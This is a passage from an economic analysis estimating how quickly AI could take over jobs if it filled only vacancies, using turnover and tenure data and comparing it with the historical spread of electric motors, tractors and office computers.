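New technologies often spread along an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. The economist Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, uses the standard form of this curve, the logistic, for the spread of AI through the tasks it will eventually automate. The analysis compares a path that goes from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption in 14.6 years with one that does so in 4.4 years. The two speeds are also useful for φ. If φ starts at 10%,

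φ(t) = 1/(1 + 9e^(−κt)),

with t in years and κ, which sets the speed, equal to 0.3 for the slow path and 1.0 for the fast one. The table gives the years until AI holds half and 90% of all jobs. The tenure columns rely on the two-group approximation whenever φ is below 1.

| AI share of vacancies (φ) | 50%, one rate of 3.3% | 90%, one rate of 3.3% | 50%, from tenure | 90%, from tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
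| 100% from the start | 1.8 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 20 |
| From 10% to 90% in 4.4 years | 3.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 22 |
| From 10% to 90% in 14.6 years | 6.9 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 28 |

The delay is never longer than ln(10)/κ, which is 2.3 years on the fast path and 7.7 years on the slow one. The delay is shorter than the time φ takes to rise because AI already takes some openings while φ is rising. If φ began at 1% instead of 10%, the maximum delay would double, to 4.6 years on the fast path and 15.4 years on the slow one, even though φ would still take as long to climb from 10% to 90%.

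Slow adoption also delays replacement much longer in some jobs than in others. When a firm fills an opening with a person, it can't give the job to AI until that person leaves, which takes ten months on average in the fast group and ten years in the slow group. An insurer that hired a 25-year-old underwriter in the last year before AI became good enough to do the job might not have that post open again until the 2040s or later.

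Levy Yeyati's paths are closer to an S-curve in the number of jobs that AI does than to an S-curve in φ. In that analysis, adoption sets the pace, and displaced workers queue for a limited supply of retraining. Cutting the transition from 14.6 years to 4.4 raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force from 8% to 26%. Turnover could keep up with such paths without any dismissals only if the remaining jobs opened at least as fast as AI took them. On a logistic path, when AI has a share a of the jobs it will eventually take, it takes the remaining ones at a rate of κa a year. On the 14.6-year path this rate never exceeds 30% a year, so there would always be enough openings if every job opened at a rate of 3.3% a month, or 40% a year.

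The two-group model gives a different answer. If the jobs AI would eventually take opened in the same pattern as jobs in general, the slow path would require more openings than there were after AI held about two fifths of those jobs. The fast path would reach that point just before AI held a quarter. From then on, adoption would fall behind the path and be limited by turnover unless firms dismissed people or found ways to use AI that needed no vacancy.

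### If AI can do only some jobs

Suppose AI can do only a fraction c of jobs, and that these open as often as the others. The share that people hold is then

H(t) = 1 − c(1 − exp(−φst)),

which levels off at 1 − c. AI never reaches half of all jobs if c is a half or less. Above that, the delay depends heavily on how close c is to a half, because AI needs a larger part of the jobs it can do and those include some that rarely open. With φ = 1 and the single rate of 3.3%, half of all jobs takes 21 months if AI can do everything, 25 months if it can do 90% of jobs, and 54 months if it can do 60%. On the tenure figures the same three cases take 3.9, 5 and 15 years.

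Scott Alexander's diffusion gap starts at the 90% case and closes when AI does half of knowledge-work jobs. If AI entered only through hiring, the gap would last about five years even with AI getting every opening it could fill, and probably longer, because professional workers stay in their jobs longer than average. Alexander gives a 25% chance to a gap of under three years, which could happen only if many employers did more than wait for vacancies, or if workers left professional jobs much more often than they do now.

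The jobs AI cannot do are unlikely to be a random selection. Many of the jobs that open most often are in kitchens, hotels and shops, where the work is physical. In the extreme case, AI could do all the jobs in the slow group and none in the fast group. It could then do 73% of jobs, and would need almost 12 years to hold half of all jobs at φ = 1. If that 73% were spread evenly over both groups, it would need between eight and nine years. Robots good enough for kitchen work would shorten this time considerably, because AI could then do the jobs that open most often.

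### What the calculations assume

All these estimates depend on employment staying roughly stable, as it is at present, with hires and separations almost equal in 2025. The tenure method also assumes that the past few decades were similar to the present. Median tenure has moved within a fairly narrow range, rising from 3.4 years in 1987 to 4.6 in 2012 and 2014, then falling to 3.9 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Among workers aged 25 and over, it has stayed at about five years for nearly four decades, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute's *While Median Tenure During Past 40 Years for Workers Remains Around Five* (2025). It stayed steady partly because men's tenure fell significantly while women's rose.

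Employment grew over those decades, bringing in new workers with short tenure, which makes jobs look as if they open sooner than they do. Correcting for growth of 1% a year would raise the share of jobs that took more than twenty years to open from 10% to about 12%. That is a small error compared with the gap between the tenure curve and the single-rate curve. Future growth would also create new posts that AI could take without waiting for anyone to leave.

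A second assumption is that jobs persist, so whenever someone leaves, the firm has a post to fill. When a plant closes, its jobs disappear and AI can't fill them. But if total employment is stable, other firms are adding about as many posts as the closing plants lose, and AI could fill those instead. The count of openings is then about right, even though many of them are at different firms from the departures. The count is too high in a recession, when layoffs rise, few firms hire, and openings fall well below separations.

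The models also ignore moves inside firms. When a manager retires and the firm promotes someone from below, there is still one outside opening, as the model assumes, but it is for a junior post. Under hiring-only adoption, AI would therefore enter such firms mostly at the bottom, and a job that firms fill only by promotion might never open to it. This would make little difference to the curves if AI could do the junior work but not the managers', but if it could do only the managers' work, it would enter much more slowly than tenure suggests.

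Finally, the models hold each job's chance of opening constant while AI spreads, although workers would probably quit less often if there were fewer vacancies elsewhere.

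## How turnover changes once AI fills the vacancies

The adoption curves leave out how AI itself would change turnover. Many people who quit do so to take another job, and nobody can quit for a job that has gone to AI. If AI filled most vacancies, fewer people would quit and fewer jobs would open, which would slow AI's spread.

### How one vacancy leads to another

Suppose a software company creates a post for a payroll manager and hires Ana, who runs payroll at an insurer. The insurer replaces her with Ben from a department store, and the store replaces Ben with Carla, who was unemployed. One new post has led to three hires. Economists call this a *vacancy chain*. The chain ends with Carla because she had no job for anyone else to fill.

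If the software company had filled its new post with AI, Ana would have stayed at the insurer and Ben at the store. AI would have filled one job, but the two openings their moves created would never have appeared.

*Job switching and job satisfaction in the U.S. labor market* (Akerlof, Rose and Yellen, 1988) uses such chains to explain why people quit more in good times. A chain starts when a firm creates a job, or when someone leaves the labor force or quits into unemployment. It ends only when a person without a job fills the vacancy. When unemployment is high, a jobless applicant is more likely to get the job, so chains are shorter and fewer people change jobs.

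Chains also depend on firms refilling the posts that people leave. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) found in federal payroll data that American workplaces often report no net change in staff for years, although people keep quitting. The paper's explanation is that firms invest heavily in creating a position, through equipment or the way they divide up tasks, and this investment survives when the worker leaves. In its model, creating a position costs as much as thirty times the usual estimates of hiring costs. Replacing people who quit accounts for about 45% of American hires, and each new position leads to about two hires on average. *Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan) reports that employers class 56% of their vacancy postings as replacements for people who quit.

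Let q be the chance that a person who fills a vacancy leaves another job to do so. The average chain then has 1/(1 − q) hires, and an average of two implies that q is a half. If AI takes a share φ of vacancies, a chain continues only when a person gets the post and that person already had a job, so its average length falls to

1/(1 − (1 − φ)q).

If q is 0.5, filling half of all vacancies with AI shortens the average chain from 2 links to 1.33, and filling all of them with AI leaves every chain with one link.

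### The effect on the 2025 rates

In 2025, monthly attrition was 2.2%, of which quits made up 2.0 percentage points. If two thirds of quits are moves to another job, and AI fills every vacancy, those moves would stop, and quits would fall to 0.67% a month and attrition to 0.87%. On the single-rate formula, AI would then need 80 months instead of 32 to reach half of all jobs, and 266 months (about 22 years) instead of 105 to reach 90%.

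The delay turns out not to depend on φ. Write a for attrition today and f for the part that remains when job moves stop, so that f = a(1 − q). The time until AI holds half the jobs is

0.693/(φa) + 0.693q/f.

The first term is the time without feedback, and the second is the added delay, which is 48 months on these figures. If AI takes only half of all vacancies, the total is 63 + 48 = 111 months. The feedback is weaker at a lower φ, because people who fill the remaining vacancies still leave their old jobs open, but it lasts longer.

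*The AI Attrition Myth*, an article by the consultancy Distribution Strategy Group, uses the two-thirds share without giving a source. Household surveys, which follow people from month to month, suggest a lower share. In February 2026, 2.28% of American workers moved straight from one employer to another, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *3-Month Moving Average of Average Probability of U.S. Workers*. In the same month, 1.82% quit into unemployment or out of the labor force, according to FRED's *Monthly Transition Rate of All U.S. Workers From Employment to Non-Employment*. Job moves were therefore 56% of the total. Including movers who had lost their previous job rather than quit makes this share too high, while counting people who quit for a job starting weeks later as leaving employment makes it too low.

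With 56% instead of two thirds, attrition falls to about 1.1% a month and AI reaches half of all jobs in 64 months. Using the chain length of two that Elsby and colleagues estimated gives 63 months. The feedback therefore seems to double the wait, and 80 months seems to be toward the upper end.

The time to half is less certain than the finding that it doubles when job moves stop. The two household rates add up to 4.1% a month, about twice the quits rate that employers report in JOLTS. If the household rates were right, the time to half would start at 17 months and rise to 38.

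These estimates also treat all jobs alike. Counting layoffs as openings, the tenure data implied that AI would take 3.9 years to reach half of all jobs. If two thirds of quits stopped, total separations would fall from 3.3% to about 2.0% a month. If turnover slowed in the same proportion in long-held and short-held jobs, the 3.9 years would become 6.5. The true delay is probably shorter, because much of the slowdown would come in jobs that AI would have entered early anyway. Rose and colleagues found that quits are most common in low-wage jobs and become rarer as tenure grows.

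### What remains when people stop changing jobs

Some departures do not depend on finding another job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026) reports 350,000 "other separations" that month, such as retirements and deaths, or about 0.2% of jobs. If these were the only source of openings and continued at that rate, AI would need 29 years to reach half of all jobs.

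People also quit to do something other than paid work. In *Quits, Layoffs, and Labor Supply*, Ellieroth and Michaud (2024) used household interviews to separate quits from layoffs among people who left employment. Between 1978 and 2024, an average of 0.85% of workers aged 25 to 55 quit into non-employment each month. About 85% of them did not look for another job. Of those who did not look, 52% were mainly caring for family, 18% were studying and 12% were ill or disabled.

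At 0.85% a month, half of the jobs held by people of that age would open in 82 months, close to the 80 in the worked example. But even these quits depend partly on the job market. A father might leave work for two years if he expects to find a job afterward, but keep his job if employers have stopped hiring people. Ellieroth and Michaud found that the rate fell by 0.33 percentage points in the recession that began in 2007, more than a third of its usual level. They also found that quits closely track workers' expectations of finding a new job, more closely than they track workers' own forecasts of whether they will quit. If the quits that remain in the worked example fell by a third, the time for half of the jobs to open would rise from 80 months to about 108.

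Distribution Strategy Group expects a steeper fall than the worked example, which leaves attrition at about 10% a year. It puts normal voluntary turnover at 15% to 20% a year and predicts that turnover could drop to the low single digits, mostly retirements, once AI is widespread. It calls this the "attrition trap", in which executives who promised to shrink their workforce through departures find that nobody is leaving. For turnover to fall that far, almost everyone who now quits to study or care for family would also have to stay at work.

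The article argues more convincingly that early adopters can shrink through attrition more easily than late ones. An insurer that stops hiring people while its competitors keep hiring will still lose staff to them. How much turnover slows depends on the share of vacancies AI fills across the whole labor market, and one firm has almost no influence on that share. For the same reason, turnover would slow less if there were jobs AI could not do. If hospitals still needed people, an insurance clerk could leave for a hospital job, and AI could fill the clerk's old post.

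A second effect would work in the opposite direction. If AI takes half of all vacancies, it holds about 7% of jobs by the end of the first year, on the figures above. If the number of jobs and the number of people wanting work stay the same, unemployment rises from 4.1% to about 11%. More of the remaining vacancies then go to jobless applicants, which shortens the chains further. At any φ below 1, the added delay would therefore be longer than 48 months. This effect would build up slowly because the mix of job seekers changes slowly. In Elsby and colleagues' model, unemployment takes more than nine months to return halfway to normal after a shock, compared with little more than one month without replacement hiring.

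### Quits rise and fall with job prospects

No economy has yet given most of its vacancies to AI, but recessions show what happens to turnover when employers cut hiring for other reasons. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US layoffs outnumbered quits from November 2008 to March 2010, during and just after the 2008–2009 slump. Monthly separations fell from 5.0 million in January 2009 to 3.8 million in October 2010 and did not return to 5.0 million until the middle of 2015, so fewer jobs opened through departures for years after the layoffs subsided.

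After the pandemic, by contrast, quitting surged. The quits rate was 2.9% in February 2022, close to a record, according to Bloomberg's *'Great Resignation' Not That Great After All, Fed Study Says*. The study Bloomberg covered, the San Francisco Fed's *"Great Resignations" Are Common During Fast Recoveries*, found waves of quitting in every fast recovery since the Second World War. The Philadelphia Fed's *What Explains the Great Resignation?* attributes part of the rise to a hiring boom that drew people into other jobs, although many others left the labor force altogether. The surge was probably smaller than it looked. *Was the Labor Market Really That Tight?*, from Employ America, a research group that favors full employment, shows that direct moves between employers rose much less in household data than quits did in JOLTS.

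Turnover has since become unusually low. CBS News' *More U.S. employees are hugging tight to their jobs. Here's why* reports that ADP's turnover rate fell to a nine-year low of 5.8% in January 2026. ADP Research gave a lower average of 5.4% for 2024, so the two figures cannot be directly comparable, and only the direction of the change is useful. ADP found this "job hugging" most visible in finance, information technology and professional services, which are among the industries most exposed to AI.

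### AI or an ordinary weak hiring market

The timing doesn't fit the feedback, although the pattern across those industries does. Irwin's figures show that the job openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and had fallen to 4% by December 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) shows the hires rate trending downward from as early as 2018. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, blames the aftereffects of the pandemic, when employers hired heavily and then became cautious about both hiring and firing. In a Dallas Fed article, *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*, Cheremukhin and Rincker (2026) likewise describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market.

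The JOLTS and ADP data also differ on where turnover has fallen. In JOLTS, the separation rate has dropped most since 2021 in restaurants, hotels and shops, where AI can do little of the work, and hardly at all in finance and insurance. If AI were the main cause, turnover should have fallen most in offices.

Recent data show no sign that the chains are shortening either. The share of workers moving directly between employers rose from 2.12% in October 2025 to 2.28% in February 2026. In September 2026, hires rose by 131,000 and quits by 321,000, according to EconoTimes' *September JOLTS Data Show Quits Up 321,000 and Hires Up 131,000* (2026). In October, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, Irwin reports, although the quits rate slipped. One month's openings prove little, but those figures would be unlikely if AI were filling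 white-collar vacancies.

AI may still matter at particular firms. CBS News quotes a web developer at the wireless carrier US Mobile who uses AI "like a junior coder" and says the company hires fewer entry-level developers than it used to. On present evidence, though, employers' ordinary caution accounts for most of the fall in turnover. That caution slows hiring-only adoption just as the feedback would, because AI can't fill a job that nobody leaves.

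### Workers also carry the know-how

Low turnover may also slow the spread of AI by keeping people who know how to use it where they are. Hobler (2025), in *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, studied the predictive AI that firms adopted mainly in the 2010s. Using LinkedIn profiles, Hobler dated a firm's adoption to the first year in which it employed someone whose job title or description mentioned AI skills. Among people changing jobs, the relative chance that a firm would hire from an earlier adopter rose by about 15% in the year it adopted AI, and later peaked at about 25%. Hiring of managers and executives from earlier adopters rose at once, while the increase for junior staff became clear only after the fourth year. Hobler takes this as a sign that firms wanted practical experience of using the technology. The pattern remained when Hobler left out the AI workers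 whose arrival had marked a firm as an adopter.

Hobler then built a model of the American labor market in which firms and workers learn from each other. In the model, predictive AI takes about 3 years to reach 5% of its potential users and 12 years to reach half. Only about 5% of adoption happens without hiring from outside, and in the early years most adoption comes from poaching. With the lower mobility and longer tenure of many European countries, the time to reach half rises by two thirds, to about 20 years.

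Part of this result follows from the model's assumptions, since an entrepreneur in the model cannot adopt the new technology without a worker. The worker also uses the technology and does not lose the job to it. Still, the mechanism would matter under hiring-only adoption. If AI took vacancies that experienced people would otherwise have moved into, fewer of those people would carry their knowledge to firms that had not yet adopted AI. The AI share of vacancies, φ, would then rise more slowly at those firms, on top of the delay from having fewer openings.

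Whether this applies to more capable AI depends on how much human help it needs. Alexander expects sufficiently capable AI to manage its own introduction. If so, firms would not need to poach anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still have to redesign work around AI, in which case firms would compete for the few who have done it before.

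## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took

If employers used AI only to fill vacancies, it could hold half of American jobs after about four years, or after six or more if people changed jobs less often as vacancies went to AI. Electric motors took about 35 years after their first use in a factory to supply half the power that drove American factory machines. Factory workers in those years left their jobs far more often than workers do now, so a shortage of openings cannot explain the delay.

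Comparisons of how long technologies took depend on whether one looks at when a technology was invented, what share of firms or people use it at all, or how much of their work they do with it. Invention, widespread use and heavy use can be decades apart. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please about the economist Paul David, dates the light bulb to 1879. By 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. A mill with one electric motor and fifty steam-driven looms already used electricity, but only for a little of its work.

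The turnover curve measures intensity, since it gives the share of jobs that AI does. It starts on the day AI can do those jobs, which may be long after AI was invented. The closest historical match is therefore the share of work done with a technology, counted from when people could first buy and use it.

### Electric motors in factories

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories ran before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the production steps.

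Electricity probably first drove machinery in a factory in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. Many early users replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Factories later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

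The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the product moved through the plant and run cranes above them. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools, but group drive still had defenders in 1926. One shoe factory in Maine turned its old line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

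The table compares Devine's total capacity for the engines and motors that drove factory machines with the capacity of electric motors alone. The electric motor figures come from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*. The 1939 total is inferred from Devine's interpolated figures for neighboring years.

| Year | All drive (million horsepower) | Electric motors | Steam, water and other drive | Electric share |
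|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 5% |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 25% |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 53% |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 9.3 | 78% |
| 1939 | 52.1 | 44.8 | 7.2 | 86% |

Electric motors reached half of the total capacity for driving machines in about 1918 and leveled off near 85%. Their share took 27 years, from about 1902 to 1929, to rise from a tenth of that final level to nine tenths. The later shares somewhat overstate how much of the work electricity did, because separate motors for a group of machines often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor that drove them all.

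Between 1909 and 1919, electric capacity in factories grew by 11.0 million horsepower and total capacity by 10.8 million, while steam and water capacity barely changed. As a group, factory owners bought motors for their new capacity and kept their old engines running, which resembles hiring-only adoption with machines in place of workers. Steam and water capacity shrank only in the 1920s, by about a third.

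David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to these old plants, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Electricity from power companies also did not become much cheaper until after 1914 to 1917. Then investment picked up, while the end of mass immigration helped raise the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, to 50% to 70% above its level a decade earlier. Manufacturing output relative to labor and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

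Turnover was high enough to allow a much faster change. The separation rates in Sundstrom's *Monthly turnover rates in manufacturing, by type of turnover* average 8.7% a month over the 1910s, more than twice today's national rate. By the single-rate formula, half of all factory jobs would have opened within 8 months and 90% within 26. The formula ignores long-held jobs, which existed then too, so the real times were longer, though probably still shorter than today's.

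Turnover also moved in the wrong direction to have been the constraint. Separations fell from 123.4 per 100 workers in 1920 to 37.1 in 1928, according to Owen's *History of Labor Turnover in the U.S.*, yet electric motors spread more in that decade than in almost any other. David and Wright suggest that electrification made employers value long-serving workers more, since one unreliable worker's error could disrupt a whole plant. Owen warns that the early figures come mostly from firms that were better than average at keeping workers, so actual turnover may have been higher.

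Electric motors mainly replaced engines, shafts and belts, so their history is better evidence of how long firms take to adopt a technology than of how long they take to replace people with it.

### Tractors on farms

Tractors replaced both horses and people on American farms. The number of horses and mules fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million to 6.0 million over the half century to 1960. These figures come from *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014), a study of whether farmers were slow to buy tractors.

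Earlier research had concluded that farmers were too slow to adopt tractors, since an average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers rent the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labor and land each year, face no credit limits and need no time to learn. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor numbers. Its settings were chosen to fit the figures for 1910 and 1960, so the model is better judged by how well it matches the years in between.

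Better tractors and changes in farm wages account for most of that path. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labor than tractors did, so higher wages made horses expensive to keep. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s.

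Gross (2017) argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that a single index of quality leaves out a crucial factor in how a technology spreads, the range of tasks it can do. The first mass-market tractor, the Fordson of 1917, sat too low to pass over growing corn or cotton. A 1922 study found that tractors of its kind could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops such as corn. The wheat states therefore bought tractors first. The corn states caught up after the Farmall, which could handle both kinds of crop, went on sale in 1925.

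| Share of farms with a tractor | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota (wheat) | 15% | 44% | 59% | 89% |
| Iowa (corn) | 9% | 29% | 55% | 79% |
| Michigan (little of either) | 3% | 20% | 33% | 72% |

Gross tested the pattern in about 1,000 Midwestern counties. From 1925 to 1930, a county with one percentage point more of its farmland in wheat gained 0.4 points more in tractor ownership, while the share in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. These results held when Gross controlled for farm size, debt, climate and New Deal payments. A shortage of credit probably doesn't explain the corn states' delay, since around 80% of Midwestern farms owned a car by 1930 but only 25% owned a tractor.

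Turnover is harder to define on a farm, because farmers and their families did most of the work and their posts rarely opened. Tractors spread across the Midwest slowly enough for turnover to look like a plausible limit, but many farmers evidently bought them without waiting for anyone to leave. Suppose each farmer stayed for 40 years and a farm could get a tractor only when a new farmer took over. Then 2.5% of farms would change hands each year, and half would have tractors after 20 years. Midwestern farms took about 25 years from 1917 to reach that share. But in North Dakota the share of farms with tractors rose from 21% to 44% between 1925 and 1930, while retirements at the assumed rate would have opened only one farm in eight.

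The 1940s come closest to hiring-only adoption. The Midwest's farm population fell by 21% between 1940 and 1945 as people left for the armed forces and war industries. Michigan lost 24% of its farm population, and the share of its farms with a tractor rose from 33% to 55%. Gross thinks labor shortages probably drove this catching up, though there are no county population figures for 1950 to test this. If so, machines replaced people who had already left. Manuelli and Seshadri put more weight on machines pushing people off the land, but their model depends on rising wages, which farmers would have had to pay if workers had better offers elsewhere.

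### Computers in offices

Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971, and IBM released its personal computer in 1981. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and about half did in 1997, so computers reached half of the workforce around 16 years after the IBM machine. That is a little faster than the 20 years Scott Alexander estimated. Turnover alone would have allowed much faster adoption, since median tenure was 3.4 years in 1987 and about half of jobs would have changed hands within that time. Employers didn't need to wait for turnover, because they could give computers to their existing workers.

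The effect on productivity took longer to appear. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then nearly twice as fast over the next decade. Paul David's 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", explained the delay by comparing computers to electric motors. Factories had gained little from electricity until they changed their buildings and methods, and offices that used computers to speed up old paperwork might likewise gain little until they reorganized. Other economists suspected that the statistics missed improvements in services that are hard to measure.

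A similar delay in productivity gains would be much less likely if AI replaced workers outright. If AI took over 10% of jobs and total output stayed the same, output per remaining worker would rise by 11%. Computers could spread for years without raising measured productivity because the people who used them were still on the payroll. If AI became common in workplaces and productivity barely rose, that would suggest that firms were using it as a tool, or that its work was worse than that of the people it replaced.

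### How long technologies took to reach other countries

The three American cases could be unusual. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to PCs and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They inferred most adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, a technology arrives as a series of improved versions. The first few add a lot to productivity and later ones add less, so the curve bends most sharply soon after arrival. They used the bend to estimate when the technology arrived and the height of the curve to estimate how intensively it was used. For steam and motor ships, this method dates adoption to 1813 in the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1868 in Argentina,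 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

These dates are estimates, and the method often failed. In the 2008 working version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs because the estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. In that version the average lag was 47 years but the median was 35, so some very long delays raise the average. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

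Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for each later decade of invention. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years. Some of this shortening may come from the data, which end in 2003 and include only country-technology pairs with more than ten years of figures. A technology invented in the 1970s could hardly show a lag of more than about 20 years, because countries that adopted it later would be left out. But the trend was almost as steep for technologies invented before 1950, which had much more time to spread, so the data cannot account for all of it. The trend also cannot continue for long, because a lag of 15 years would shrink to zero for technologies invented 35 years later.

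*How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, which again declined over time. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones.

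A technology can arrive quickly and still be used lightly. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats intensity of use as separate from arrival. Intensity depends on factors such as barriers to adoption and distortions in particular industries. In the World Intellectual Property Organization paper, developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. The arrival lag for AI has nearly disappeared, because anyone with an internet connection can try a new model soon after its release. The share of work AI does can still rise slowly, and turnover could limit only that share, not how soon AI arrives.

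### The actual times beside turnover

The table compares how long each technology took to reach half of its measure with how long it would have taken for half of the relevant jobs to open.

| Technology | Counted from | Years to reach half | Years for turnover to open half of the jobs | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of US factory drive | First factory use, 1883 | 35 | Under 1 at the single rate for the 1910s, probably less than 4 with long-held jobs | Old plants that still worked, costly power, redesign of factories |
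| Tractors, share of Midwestern farms | Fordson, 1917 | About 25 | 20 if farms changed hands only after 40-year careers | Machines unsuited to row crops, low wages |
| Computers, share of US workers using one at work | IBM PC, 1981 | About 16 | 3.4 | Probably cost, and the time offices took to reorganize |

Counting from the first motors and tractors makes adoption look slower compared with turnover, because those machines could do much less than later ones. Counting from the later Farmall model, tractors reached half of Iowa's farms in about 13 years. That is still several times as long as it would take for half of today's American jobs to open through turnover.

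Turnover could still limit a technology that spreads as slowly as these. Openings become scarcer over time, while use of a new technology usually grows fastest in the middle of its spread. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Under hiring-only adoption, the tenure data imply about 20 years for the same stretch, which is within that range.

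In the two-group model of jobs, on a 27-year path like that of electric motors, AI would take up to 16% of the remaining jobs each year, while only about 10% of the long-held jobs would open. Openings would keep up until AI held about three fifths of the jobs it would eventually take, then fall behind. On a 30-year path, they would fall behind at about two thirds. Both points would come earlier if people also quit less often as AI filled vacancies. So if AI spread at a historically normal speed, turnover would limit it little in the first decade but substantially after that, unless firms dismissed people or found ways around the need for a vacancy.

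### Reasons AI might spread faster, and the replies

Offices can use AI without new buildings because their staff already have computers and an internet connection. Technologies that fit existing equipment can spread quickly. In Gross's data for Iowa, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed rose from 0.7% in 1933 to 90% in 1940, while the share of farms with tractors rose from 29% in 1930 to 55% in 1940. Farmers could try the seed cheaply on part of a field and choose again every spring, whereas a team of horses or a tractor lasted for years.

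But hybrid corn spread much more slowly outside the Corn Belt. It covered only 4% of North Dakota's corn acreage in 1940, probably in part because breeders had to develop varieties suited to each region. Patel's example of the biologist's slides and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tacit knowledge suggest that a general AI model might similarly need to be adapted to the habits and unwritten knowledge of each workplace.

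A mill owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor without changing the rest of the factory, but gained little by it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect firms that add AI to existing jobs to gain little as well. The comparison has an important weakness, though, because early motors saved less than 1% of total cost, while an AI that did a whole job could save most of that worker's wage. A firm would then have a strong reason to replace the worker even if it never redesigned anything.

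That saving depends on AI doing the whole job, and tractors are the better guide on this point. The 1922 study found that a corn farmer who bought a tractor still needed four to six horses for the work it could not do, while five or six horses could do all the farm's work without one. A tractor that did 38% of the operations therefore replaced hardly any horses. Similarly, a small insurance office might still need a clerk even if AI did most of the clerk's tasks. A company with 200 clerks could give the remaining tasks to fewer people, so partial automation would reduce its hiring sooner. The corn states' rapid catch-up after the Farmall suggests that replacement could speed up suddenly once AI could handle the last few tasks in a job.

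Unlike motors or tractors, AI could also help install itself, and Scott Alexander's case for a short diffusion gap rests largely on this. Such help would shorten delays caused by a lack of expertise, including the shortage of experienced staff that Hobler found among firms adopting predictive AI. But a lack of expertise was only part of the problem with electric motors. Engineers broadly agreed on the best arrangement by 1904, yet it spread widely only in the 1920s, after power had become cheaper and owners had reason to build new plants. Even with an AI adviser, a mill owner in 1904 might sensibly have kept the old mill.

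A competent staff is an office's closest equivalent to old factory equipment that still works. A mill owner had already paid for the steam engine, so an electric motor saved money only if it cost less than the engine's fuel and upkeep. But a firm pays wages every month, so replacing a worker saves money if AI and dismissal together cost less than the worker's full wages. If dismissal costs are modest, office workers are less protected from replacement by AI than steam engines were from replacement by electric motors.

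## How earlier occupations lost their workers

Under hiring-only adoption, employers would keep their current workers and not replace those who leave, much as factory owners in the 1910s kept their old steam engines until they wore out. The economist Michael Webb thinks automation usually happens this way. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he uses the term "natural wastage" for workers who leave of their own accord. He gives the example of a McDonald's that has automated everything. He says half its staff leave within six months anyway, so it could stop hiring and have no employees a year later without firing anyone. At a steady rate, a quarter of them would still be there after a year, but the restaurant would have lost most of its staff without layoffs.

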